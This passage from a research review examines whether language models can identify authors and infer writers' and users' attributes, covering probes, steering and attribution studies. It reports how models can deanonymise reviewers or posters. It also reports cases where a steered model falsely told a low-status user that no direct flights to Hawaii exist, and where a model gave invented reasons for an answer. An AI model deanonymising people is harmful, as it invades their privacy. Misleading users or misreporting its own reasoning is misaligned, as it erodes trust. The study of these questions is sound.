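The conclusion about Flan-T5 is well supported. The model could barely identify these novelists at first, but it learned to tell them apart after training on about 1,080 sentences from each, and part of what it learned carried over to an unseen book. The conclusion about Llama-3 depends on an assumption. Hicke and Mimno reason that an untuned model can name the author only by having memorized the text or by matching it to a profile of the author's style. They think the model is unlikely to have such profiles, so they attribute every correct answer to memory. But whether models have such profiles is the question in dispute. The correlation with fame doesn't settle the question, because a model trained on more text by and about Dickens would have more opportunity both to memorize his sentences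 and to learn his style.

Character names are a third way a model could identify the author. One of Hicke and Mimno's sample sentences mentions Mrs. Sowerberry, a character in *Oliver Twist*, and a model that had read only a plot summary could work out that Dickens wrote it. For the fine-tuned models, hiding proper nouns had a fairly small effect on accuracy for the withheld novels. Hicke and Mimno do not report the same test on the untuned Llama-3, where it would have been more informative. A test on writing by these novelists that no model could have seen would be stronger still, but it is hard to arrange because they died long ago.

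#### What the novelist models relied on

Hicke and Mimno altered the test sentences to find out which features convey style. Hiding common function words greatly reduced the fine-tuned models' accuracy, but hiding the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it at least as much. This result departs from the stylometric tradition of Mosteller and Wallace, which relies mainly on function words. Shuffling the word order reduced Flan-T5 XL's accuracy below that of a simple classifier that only counts words. Removing capitals and punctuation slightly lowered accuracy in identifying authors but had little effect on identifying genres.

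They also examined the internal workings of Flan-T5 XL. They could not do this for Llama-3 because their compressed version did not give access to the necessary values. One method estimated each word's contribution to the answer. It picked out rare words when they averaged the contributions and common words when they summed them, which told them little about style. A second method measured how much attention the model paid to each word while producing an author's name. Pronouns featured more than any other type of function word, especially "her" and "she" for female authors. This may reflect the novels' characters as much as the authors' style.

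The third analysis comes closest to showing something about individual writers. Flan-T5 turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, and Hicke and Mimno averaged these vectors for each author. The fine-tuned model identified authors more accurately the more their use of words differed from the general average (a correlation of 0.57) and the more similar it was between the training and test sentences (0.66). Both correlations are across 27 authors, and the vectors came from the model before fine-tuning. The results suggest that Flan-T5's activations carry information about how an author uses words, but do not establish that the model's answers depend on it.

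### Wrong names and famous names

If models rely on recall and reputation to attribute text, they should do badly on obscure authors and name someone else instead. Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, found this pattern in three older open models. They took the ten books most downloaded from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, in March 2024. They split the books into 400-word passages and asked each model who the author was.

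The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, named the author of every sampled passage from *Pride and Prejudice* and *Great Expectations*. For three novels by the 18th-century writer Tobias Smollett, it was right for 87 of 486 passages, gave a wrong name for 381 and gave no name for 18. Each of Smollett's novels had about twice as many downloads as *Great Expectations*, so downloads did not explain the difference. But Wikipedia mentioned *Great Expectations* 2,489 times and each Smollett novel at most 46 times. Across the ten books, accuracy rose with the number of mentions, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.86 depending on the model. Those correlations are based on very little data, because there are only ten books and Smollett wrote three of them.

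Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, studied the effect of fame on a larger scale. They asked 11 models who wrote published quotations of 5 to 30 words, and measured fame by the number of Google results for the author's name. Every model was more accurate for more famous authors, and this relationship was strongest for the most accurate models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named the right author only about a quarter of the time. Quotations this short contain little evidence of style, so the task mostly tests memory.

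Berman and colleagues found that even among equally famous Black and White men and women, those two models named White men correctly about 10 percentage points more often than any other group. In a rough check, how often quotations and authors' names appear together online did not explain the gap. The models also left out names they could have given. GPT-5.1 identified a quotation as Alice Walker's when asked directly, but omitted her name when asked to summarize the context in which the quotation was written. When asked for such summaries, it named nobody for 47% of quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women.

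Models' tendency to guess famous names makes some of their correct answers less impressive, the same problem as in Piper's test. But wrong guesses do not always name famous authors. When the fine-tuned models that Hicke and Mimno tested were wrong, they often named George Gissing, one of the less famous novelists in the set.

Guessing famous names cannot explain the ICML results, because a model that always gave the same name would typically be right about once in 3,300 reviews. Fame could still determine who is identifiable, because the model might have seen more facts about famous people or more of their prose. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

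### Surface cues

A model can also appear to recognize an author when it is relying on a cue as crude as length. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) demonstrated this in *Style, Not Self* by showing a model two AI-written solutions to a programming problem, one of them its own, and asking which it had written. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time when the other solution came from Grok 4 Fast, but always choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote shorter code than the models it was compared with, did much worse than chance against all of them. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one.

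In another task, judges were given two solutions and the names of the two models that had written them, and had to pick the solution written by one of those models. On two pairs of models, every judge did worse than chance. The judges could tell the two styles apart but matched them to the wrong names, so a model can be sensitive to style without knowing whose style it is. An early version of the prompt happened to list the names in the same order as the solutions, and most judges scored 86–99% from the order alone.

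Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and other documentation from the code, renamed local variables and standardized the formatting, while keeping the programs working as well as before. Of the 12 results they retested, 10 fell to chance, and the other 2 tracked a remaining difference in length. A simple trained classifier could still tell most pairs apart, so the code still contained information about who wrote it, but the models failed to use that information when asked.

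These experiments don't transfer easily to human authors. Length may be enough to decide between two candidates, but not to pick out one reviewer among thousands. Most of the five main models were also small or fast versions in their model families, and all five were well behind the best models of late 2026. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of prose texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

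Some of the habits that Opus 5.5 cited are superficial, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and GPT's curly quotation marks. They are still relevant, because stylometry has always relied on small habits, such as Hamilton's use of "upon", which is just as superficial. A cue undermines the claim that a model recognizes a writer's style only if it is unrelated to that writer's habits, like the order of names in a prompt. In other cases, even a superficial cue is something the model has learned about the writer.

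### What the models' explanations are worth

The models' own explanations seem to support the sceptics' view that content identifies reviewers, but the evidence a model mentions may differ from the evidence it used. Desai and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol sort the explanations for 5,000 ICML reviews by the kinds of evidence they mentioned. Fable 5.2 was right more often when it mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often when it mentioned the format of the review (a correlation of −0.36). But content is easier to put into words than the rhythm of a sentence, and a model that has no idea who wrote a review can still remark on its format.

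A model can also give a right answer with a false explanation. In an example from Adewumi and colleagues, LLaMA-2 correctly attributed a passage to Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. Its explanation was that the passage came from a chapter called "The Pro and the Contra" and that the language, style and content made the author clear. *Crime and Punishment* has no chapter titles, and "Pro and Contra" is part of *The Brothers Karamazov*. The model probably recalled the book and then produced the kind of justification that usually follows such an answer.

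A model may give an accurate reason for its answer even if that reason had no influence on it. Desai and colleagues tested one such reason in a related task, in which models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In about a tenth of its explanations for human-written texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text placed it before the arrival of language models. The researchers took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its 190 verdicts on either the prose or the ideas, about as many as when the same prompt was run twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts on the ideas, compared with 11 when rerun. These results suggest that the date seldom decided Opus 5.5's verdicts, although Opus 5.5 probably cited the date in only some of the 190 documents.

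Writing down the evidence may help a model reach its answer. Some models were more accurate when asked to list their observations before answering, and GPT-6.1 Sol gained over 10 percentage points in one category. But the strongest models also do hidden reasoning before they write anything for the user, so they may have already chosen a name when they begin the explanation.

Editing a text is a better test of why a model attributes it to a particular author than reading the model's explanation. Fable 5.2 cited sentences beginning with "For" among its reasons for attributing "Lost Child" to Joyce Carol Oates. Someone could rewrite those sentences, leave the rest of the story unchanged and see whether the model still names her.

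## The view that models infer kinds of writer, not individuals

A middle view is that models respond to how people write as well as to what they write about, but that the weights store nothing about any one individual's style. On this view, a model infers what kind of person wrote a text, such as their rough age, country, job and opinions, and whether they tend to hedge or joke. It gives a name only when that description fits a person covered in its training data.

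This view would explain why other chatbots, when they failed to recognize Piper's unpublished writing, often named better-known essayists with an overlapping readership, such as Yglesias and Alexander. A reader's comment under *language models model us*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking GPT-3 which famous authors an unknown writer most resembles. GPT-3 could answer this even if its training data included similar authors but nothing by the unknown writer.

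### Language models as models of agents

Much of the idea comes from Andreas, whose invented encyclopedia had three types of author. The encyclopedia illustrates a general account of where text comes from. A person has beliefs about the world (B) and desires about how it should be (D). These lead to an intention to communicate something (I), and the intention produces an utterance (U):

(B, D) ~ p(agent), then I ~ p(intention | B, D), then U ~ p(utterance | I)

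A language model sees only text in training, but that text depends on hidden variables, such as the writer's beliefs, so inferring them helps the model predict the text. Suppose a text begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone has defended this belief in writing, so remembering particular authors doesn't help. To continue the text plausibly, the model has to predict what else a person who believes this would believe.

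Andreas claims that existing models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these representations affect what the models write. One piece of evidence is a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a small network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held it at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. The neuron therefore meets both conditions for representation, because it carries information about the review and the network uses that information. But the same customer can love one product and hate the next, so the neuron tracks the purpose of a text and not who wrote it.

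The account doesn't distinguish people by name, since it treats two people with the same beliefs and desires as the same agent. It also doesn't obviously cover habits that serve no purpose, such as Hamilton's use of "upon", which are the best evidence in stylometry. Andreas concedes that real models infer agents less reliably than the toy network did. For example, GPT-3 contradicted a story about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died by adding that she always made it for them as a child.

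### Guessing facts about a writer

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles, which contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They asked the models for each person's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that was right 85.5% of the time and the right answer among its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy was highest for sex (97.8%) and lowest for income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. Among Meta's Llama-2 models, the smallest scored 51% and the largest 66%.

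The researchers inferred the Reddit users' attributes from their comments, without asking the users for the true answers, and kept the labels they were at least "quite certain" about. That left 1,066 labels, about two of the eight attributes per person. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about attributes those readers could infer. It would presumably have done worse on the rest.

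*language models model us* gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 300 words from essays that people had written for their dating profiles in 2012, then compared the model's guesses about the writers with what they had said about themselves. The study excluded profiles containing words that revealed the writer's gender.

| Attribute | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
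| College education | 79% | 56% |
| Age (30 or under, or over 30) | 66% | 53% |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 93% |

The baseline relies only on how common each answer is. The model did much better than the baseline on gender, ethnicity and education, and a little better on age. It did much worse on sexual orientation because it too often labeled straight people as not straight.

Models keep much of this ability when explicit statements are removed. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymizer that deleted the places, names, dates, ages and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the attributes that human readers had found easiest, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, which regional slang and passing references had revealed.

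*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) shows how such references combine. A short post mentions a roundabout near the Industrial Area, a crowded mall before the sunset prayer, the price of karak tea, and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. "Roundabout" and "mall" suggest the Gulf, the Industrial Area is a district of Doha, and a schoolchild in 2010 would now be about 28 to 33. None of these clues depends on the writer's style. Studies of attribute inference seldom separate what people mention from how they write, so they are stronger evidence that models infer kinds of people than that models do so from style.

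Figures for current models are scarcer. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy researchers concentrate too much on memorization, found that only 5.8% of the published work it surveyed dealt with indirect attribute inference. The most direct test of recent models, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), is a case study of errors. It gave six frontier models texts by people of recorded ages, and chose three in which the formality of the writing did not match the stereotype for the writer's age. The models misjudged ages, stated their confidence poorly, and did not correct themselves when asked to explain. Older people tend to write more formally in ordinary web text, so a model can score well by treating formality as a sign of age. Three texts cannot give an error rate, but the errors are what one would expect from a model that assigns writers to familiar types.

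Some researchers now try to rule out such guesses. *GraphProfiler* (2026) prompts the model not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference. This is sensible for measuring a threat to privacy, but less suited to finding out what a model has inferred, because it discards weak guesses that might still help to single out a person when combined.

### What models represent about their users

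A chatbot's user is also a writer, and researchers have studied what models infer about users. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat. They found no suitable conversations labelled with users' details, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 in which the user had a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added words such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation, then trained linear probes to predict the user's details from the activations at the last token.

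They then tested whether the model's answers depended on these attributes. To do this, they trained separate probes on the activations at the end of the user's message. Each probe gives a direction in activation space. They changed what the model wrote by adding that direction to the activations in ten of its layers as it replied, a technique called steering. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model toward opposite values, such as an adolescent and an older adult, and counted a success if GPT-4 could tell which answer was for which user.

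Some of the effects were disturbing. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words and short strings of letters, and it did about as well as the probes that read the model's activations.

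| Attribute | Probe on activations | Classifier on wording | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 97% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written these users to display their attributes, so the text already revealed them. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so the classifier had partly learned the style of the model playing the user. Garg concludes that we can't tell from the probes' scores whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users.

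Steering avoids this objection because it tests what the model uses. But a steering vector might change the style of a reply directly, so a reply could sound as if it were meant for a teenager without the model having inferred that the user is one. The false statement about flights to Hawaii is harder to explain as a change of tone.

Chen and colleagues also showed 19 real people the probes' readings as they chatted. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everybody would have scored at least 82%, because all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" category of 18 to 64, and 11 were women.

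Later work used more natural conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took about 58,000 texts, roughly half real chats and half prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and had each model answer multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. They wanted to capture the model's beliefs, so they did not check whether the answers were true. They then learned to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers. Adding these numbers to the activations of a copy that had not seen the conversation made the copy give the same answers.

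In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with this compressed description changed the model's answer about the user to the intended one 78% of the time, compared with 21% for raw activations and 13% for a random vector. The advantage over raw activations was smaller in the other two models. Changing the intent a model inferred for a user also changed whether it refused a harmful request.

Two of Holmov and colleagues' other results matter more for the middle view. Probes trained on conversations in which users state their attributes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on more conversations of that kind, depending on the model. On natural conversations they scored only 0.39 to 0.43, while probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. So a model represents a stated attribute, as in "I am a woman", differently from one that is only hinted at. When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama toward a new value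 for one attribute, its answers about the other twelve also changed, on average 37% of the time. The attributes are linked in the model, as they would be if it represented types of people.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes and the models' own answers to track what models inferred about users' demographics during a conversation. Topics stereotypically associated with a group shifted the inference toward that group. For some groups, the shift persisted even when the user had stated a different identity at the start.

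Wording can matter as well as topic. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared matched prompts phrased in ways associated with women and with men. Steering a model toward the phrasing associated with women made its replies more hesitant. The model may be inferring what kind of person is writing, but a simpler explanation is that it copies the tone of the prompt without inferring anything about gender.

All these experiments concern the person talking to the model. Post-training teaches a chatbot to serve its user, so it may track that person more closely than the author of a pasted document.

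### How many attributes single out one person

Choosing one name from the 3,672 on the ICML 2020 reviewer list takes log₂(3,672), or about 11.8 bits. A yes-or-no attribute that splits the candidates evenly gives one bit. Twelve independent attributes of this kind can distinguish 2¹² = 4,096 people, so a model could use them to identify any reviewer on the list without knowing anything about individual prose styles.

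Real attributes give much less information, partly because they are correlated. If a fraction p of the remaining candidates have an attribute, learning that the writer has it gives log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reviewer in ten works in Britain and one in eight uses British spelling. Separately, those facts give 3.3 and 3 bits. But if 90% of the reviewers in Britain use British spelling, the spelling adds only 0.15 bits once we know that the writer works there. Together, the two facts give about 3.5 bits, not 6.3.

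Many attributes also fail to distinguish people within a particular group. Education and occupation can do a lot to narrow down who a stranger on Reddit is, but they barely narrow a list of ICML reviewers, nearly all of whom are highly educated computer scientists. Reviewers differ in their specialities, favourite methods and opinions. The middle view therefore has to explain the ICML results with much the same evidence as the view that topic and clues explain everything.

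How precisely a model infers an attribute also matters. Staab and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to uniquely identify half of the US population. Most of the identifying information comes from the date of birth. If ages were spread evenly over 80 years, an exact date of birth would provide 14.8 bits of information, but the age range of 28 to 33 inferred for the writer in Doha would provide only 3.7.

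Finally, models make mistakes. Studies usually score one attribute at a time, as in the formal definition in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), but identifying a person depends on the combination. If a model is right about each of eight attributes 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right for only 27% of people. Even when a yes-or-no attribute splits the group evenly, an answer that is 85% reliable provides only 0.39 bits of information, so picking out one reviewer would take about 30 such answers.

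A rare combination of traits can instead point to an individual, as in the *Nature Sustainability* review that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly. The reviewer's stated field and their reading of the Easterlin paradox are correlated, since wellbeing researchers are the people most likely to have a view on it. British spelling with slightly non-native syntax is mostly unrelated to both, so it could rule out most of the remaining specialists. Desai and colleagues report that the model gave its answer with 27% confidence, roughly what four equally likely candidates would give. If 2,000 people study wellbeing (another invented figure), narrowing them to four takes about 9 bits of information. A specialist position held by one in 50 of them would supply 5.6 bits, and language habits shared by one in ten would supply the other 3.3.

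To name a writer, a model that has correctly inferred a dozen attributes must also match them to a person, which requires stored facts about thousands of mostly obscure researchers. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of ICML reviews by people whose names it rated as most familiar, and for none by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. This fits the need for stored facts, but it would fit equally well if the model had learned how the familiar people write.

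### Where the two views disagree

If models infer only kinds of writer, they should recognize people across genres and topics only when the identifying attributes are still visible. A machine-learning researcher's speciality shows in both their papers and their peer reviews, so recognizing them in both is compatible with either view. Recognizing the same researcher from a restaurant review would be stronger evidence that models represent individuals. Piper's school report and fantasy novel come closest to this test, and they seem to favour that view. But both come from one person, whom Claude may be unusually likely to name.

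The views also differ on two writers who share all the obvious attributes, such as colleagues of the same age and training who work on the same problems. A model that infers only kinds should give the better-known name for both. Among the private reviews that six volunteers gave to Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 named the writer of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior volunteers, but only 23% of those by the other four. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 71% and 14%. This pattern hints that the models infer kinds, but they may simply have been trained on more text by the senior volunteers. Counting how often the models credited a junior colleague's review to a senior one would help to decide between these explanations.

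Forums on a single subject are harder for the middle view to explain. Fable 5.2 named the right account for most comments in the C++ forum, where most members presumably write software and all discuss the same language. A defender can reply that members differ in the compilers they use and the proposals they support. But if a kind can be so narrow that it contains one person, the middle view predicts that a model can attribute the same texts as the view that models infer individuals does. The two views would then differ only on whether the model reaches the name through facts about the person or through their way of writing.

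If a model identifies writers by working through clues one by one, more reasoning should improve its accuracy. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as very familiar, Desai and colleagues found almost no improvement, with 88% accuracy at the lowest reasoning setting and 89% at the highest. On accounts it rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. Deliberately narrowing down candidates from clues may therefore matter for less familiar accounts, though Desai and colleagues compare the gain to the way reasoning helps models recall rare facts. For very familiar accounts, any narrowing must happen largely in the activations, with little written reasoning.

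Steering could test this view directly. If a model names someone as the author because it has inferred that the writer is British, steering it toward an American writer without changing the text should make it give a different name.

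## Can authorship be read from a model's activations, and do its answers use it?

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its activations as it processes a passage. They can then probe the activations for information about the author, or replace some of them and see whether the output changes. Most of this work concerns related questions, such as whether two passages have the same author or whether a human or an AI wrote a text.

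### How a linear probe works

To test whether a model's activations distinguish Virginia Woolf's prose from George Eliot's, a researcher could run a few hundred passages by each writer through the model and save one vector per passage from the residual stream at a chosen layer. The researcher can use the vector at the last token, which is the only one that can reflect the whole passage, because each position in a text-generating model draws only on itself and earlier positions. The usual alternative is to average the vectors at all positions.

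Call the saved vector h. In a small model it might have 2,048 numbers. The probe computes

P(Woolf) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where w is a list of 2,048 weights, w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until it gives high probabilities to the Woolf passages and low ones to the Eliot passages. The model itself stays fixed. The researcher then scores passages that played no part in the fitting, and repeats the procedure at each layer. A linear probe is too simple to work out much for itself, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already put the information into an accessible form.

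A probe may still succeed without detecting authorship. If passages from *Mrs Dalloway* are in both the training set and the test set, the probe can do well by detecting traces of the characters' names. A grouped split prevents this by keeping everything from one source in the same set. Hicke and Mimno used this kind of split when they withheld a whole novel by each author.

A probe with thousands of weights can also fit almost any labelling of a few hundred passages, even a random one. Researchers therefore shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, after which accuracy on unseen passages should fall to chance. If it doesn't, something in the procedure is inflating accuracy, such as choosing the best layer by looking at the test results.

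The activations are computed from the text, so they cannot contain more information about its author than the text does. A probe's good score may only mean that the wording gives the author away. To check for this, researchers compare the probe with a baseline, often a classifier trained on n-grams (short sequences of words or characters). Garg's word-based classifier, which matched the probes for users' age and gender, was one such baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) gives a similar comparison for programming. A probe on the activations at the end of a prompt predicted whether the model's first attempt at some code would pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.881. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, so its margin over chance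 was about two-fifths of the probe's.

Even when a probe passes all these checks, the model may not use the information the probe found, because later layers respond to only some combinations of the numbers in the residual stream. For example, a model has to keep track of punctuation to predict the next word, so a probe will be able to read the writer's punctuation habits whether or not any later layer uses them to identify the writer. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

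### What probes have found about human authors

The activations of ordinary generative models are a surprisingly poor summary of style. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) compared 40 ways of turning a text into a vector, on tasks such as authorship verification and finding other texts by the same writer. Two models trained only to predict the next token, OPT-1.3B and Qwen3.5-4B-Base, scored about 37 out of 100. Weighted n-gram counts scored 41, and the best encoders trained for style scored about 51.

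Most of these tasks compare vectors directly, so they could miss stylistic information that is present but outweighed by content. But the two generative models also did badly on the benchmark's linear probes for linguistic features, scoring 46% and 43%, compared with 56% for n-grams and 20% for chance. Rivera Soto and colleagues used only the vector at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word. Both models are also far smaller than those that name reviewers.

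Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, come closest to probing for named human authors in a model that writes text. They cut novels into short chunks and saved the last token's vector after each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. With long enough chunks and deep enough layers, a linear probe distinguished Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90% accuracy. Because there was only one novel per writer, the probe may have learned to tell the books apart rather than the writers.

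Their test with 13 novels is more informative. A small non-linear probe identified the right book for 75% of 128-token chunks, where chance is about 8%. It confused books by the same author at rates from 6.6% to 45.6%, depending on the author (44.8% for Woolf's two novels), compared with 1.5% to 3.3% for books by different authors. This is consistent with the activations reflecting something that a writer carries from book to book, although period, setting and favourite subjects also carry over.

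Two further results suggest that the probes relied on vocabulary and subject matter as much as on sentence structure. When Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each chunk, a probe still separated Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy. Shuffling leaves a probe with much the same information as an n-gram classifier. They also trained a probe to tell Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Victor Hugo's *Ninety-Three* in French. It was right 79% of the time in French and 82% in English translation, which replaces nearly all of an author's words but keeps the story. Sarfati and colleagues argue that memorization and topic may not explain their results, based on a further check with synthetic text. They did not test whether the model's writing depends on what the probes found.

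They report that authorship is readable in deep layers but not in early ones. This is partly because they read only the last token's vector. At the input, that vector represents only the token itself, and it takes several layers to gather information from the rest of the chunk.

Early layers matter a good deal in encoders that compare whole texts. Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Insights*, trained a six-layer encoder to give similar vectors to texts by the same person. They compared texts at the input and at every layer, then combined the seven similarity scores. Trained on fan fiction and tested on Reddit, the encoder put the right author among its top eight candidates 21.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% for a version that used only the last layer. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 56.7% and 37.1%. On new fan fiction, the extra layers made the encoder slightly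 worse, at 51.8% compared with 55.4%.

Alshomary and colleagues then left out one layer at a time. Leaving out early layers made the encoder trained on fan fiction less accurate on Reddit and Amazon but more accurate on fan fiction, where the later layers mattered most. The encoders trained on Amazon and Reddit showed a broadly similar pattern. So the features that identify a writer across genres may be fairly simple and close to the wording itself, while later layers may pick up habits specific to one genre. A model trained only to predict text may distribute stylistic features across its layers differently.

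### Replacing activations to see what the output depends on

Activation patching needs two inputs that give different outputs. The researcher reruns one of them with some of its activations replaced by those from the other. The result is usually a percentage:

recovery = (s_patched − s_corrupt) / (s_clean − s_corrupt) × 100

Here s is a score that the model produces. For example, suppose an encoder gives a similarity of 0.8 to two passages by the same author (the clean score) and 0.5 when a stranger wrote the second one (the corrupt score). If patching layer 12 raises the corrupt score to 0.74, recovery is 80%, so the activations at layer 12 carried most of the difference. The formula is unstable when the clean and corrupt scores are close. If they are 0.51 and 0.50, a change of 0.02 counts as 200% recovery.

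Kulumba and colleagues used patching to explain why their encoders differed fourfold in accuracy despite nearly identical probe results. They had fine-tuned ModernBERT, a network with 149 million parameters, on scholarly papers. Each training example had an anchor passage, a passage from another paper by the same team, and a passage by a different team in the same field. An "author" in this study is a whole team.

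One encoder averaged all the token vectors in each passage and compared the averages. Another matched each token of the anchor to the most similar token in the other passage and added up the similarities. A third did the same with pairs of neighbouring tokens. The off-the-shelf model was E5, which was trained for search.

| Scoring method | Right passage in top 20 | Word length, best probe (R²) | Layer where the authorship signal consolidates |
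|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 12.1% | 0.575 | 10 |
| Best match for each token | 48.5% | 0.580 | 16 |
| Best match for each pair of tokens | 49.7% | 0.579 | 15 |
| E5 | 16.7% | 0.576 | not tested |

R² is the share of the variation between passages that the probe accounts for. The probes learned from 10,000 passages and predicted the features of 2,000 others. E5 was better than the averaging encoder at finding the right passage, although it wasn't trained to recognize authors. The averaging encoder that Kulumba and colleagues probed and patched also learned how much weight to give each layer, which had made little difference in earlier work.

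The patching experiment used 148 triplets of passages of about 130 tokens from the ten most frequent teams. Each triplet had an anchor, a right passage and a wrong passage, and the right and wrong passages differed in length by at most five tokens. In 50 triplets, an unrelated team in the same field wrote the wrong passage. In another 50, the wrong passage shared at least one author with the anchor. In the remaining 48, the right passage came from a different discipline than the anchor, so that shared vocabulary would not help.

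They ran the wrong passage through the encoder, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the right passage, and then ran the remaining layers. Because the percentage formula is unstable, they relied mainly on how often the encoder still ranked the right passage first, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The table's last column gives the first layer at which this figure passed 75%.

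Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference to how each scoring method distributes the training signal. Averaging gives every token an equal share, so the encoder has to arrange its vectors early on to make their average identify the team. Matching tokens one by one changes only the tokens selected as best matches, which the encoder can keep refining up to the last layers. Early in training, the token-matching encoder seems to have relied on exact word matches in layers 5 to 10, but it stopped using this shortcut as training went on.

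The layer numbers should be treated with caution. If the right passage's activations replaced the wrong passage's at every position, the remaining layers would compute the same thing they compute for the right passage, and recovery would be complete at any layer. The reported recovery is near or below chance in many of the earlier layers, so the replacement must have been incomplete in a way the method description does not specify. The comparison between probe results and accuracy does not depend on the patching.

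When the wrong passage shared an author with the anchor, the encoders ranked it above the right one in 34% to 44% of triplets, compared with 2% to 10% when the teams had no author in common. The encoders may be responding to one person's writing within a joint paper, or to subject matter, which co-authors who publish together repeatedly also share.

### Answers that do not follow what the activations contain

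Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, made the same kind of comparison in models that answer questions. The property was whether a human or an AI had written a text. The study tested six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each as a base model and after post-training: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, plus Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

The texts were German and came in three sets. The first had 61 unpublished chat messages by students and 239 counterparts by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all cut to 25 words. The second had 103 segments from 14 newspaper articles and AI imitations of them. As far as Laubrock knows, the human articles had never been available in digital form. The third had 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half from the books and half by ChatGPT.

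The study measures how well a judge separates the two classes with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a statistic from psychology:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is an AI text that the judge calls AI, and a false alarm is a human text that it calls AI. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. d′ is z of the hit rate minus z of the false-alarm rate, so a judge with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 1 − (−1), or about 2. A judge that says "AI" too readily raises both rates, so d′ separates ability from bias. A d′ of zero means the judge does no better than chance, and a negative d′ means it calls human texts AI more often than it calls AI texts AI.

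The models often gave the same answer to almost every text, so Laubrock did not count their answers. For each text, the study took the difference between the log probabilities of the German words for "AI" and "human". It then computed the AUC of these scores and converted it to d′ with the formula d′ = √2 · z(AUC). This matches the standard d′, which is computed from hit and false-alarm rates, if the scores of both classes follow normal curves with equal spread. A d′ of 2 means that the AI text gets the higher score in 92% of pairs of one AI text and one human text.

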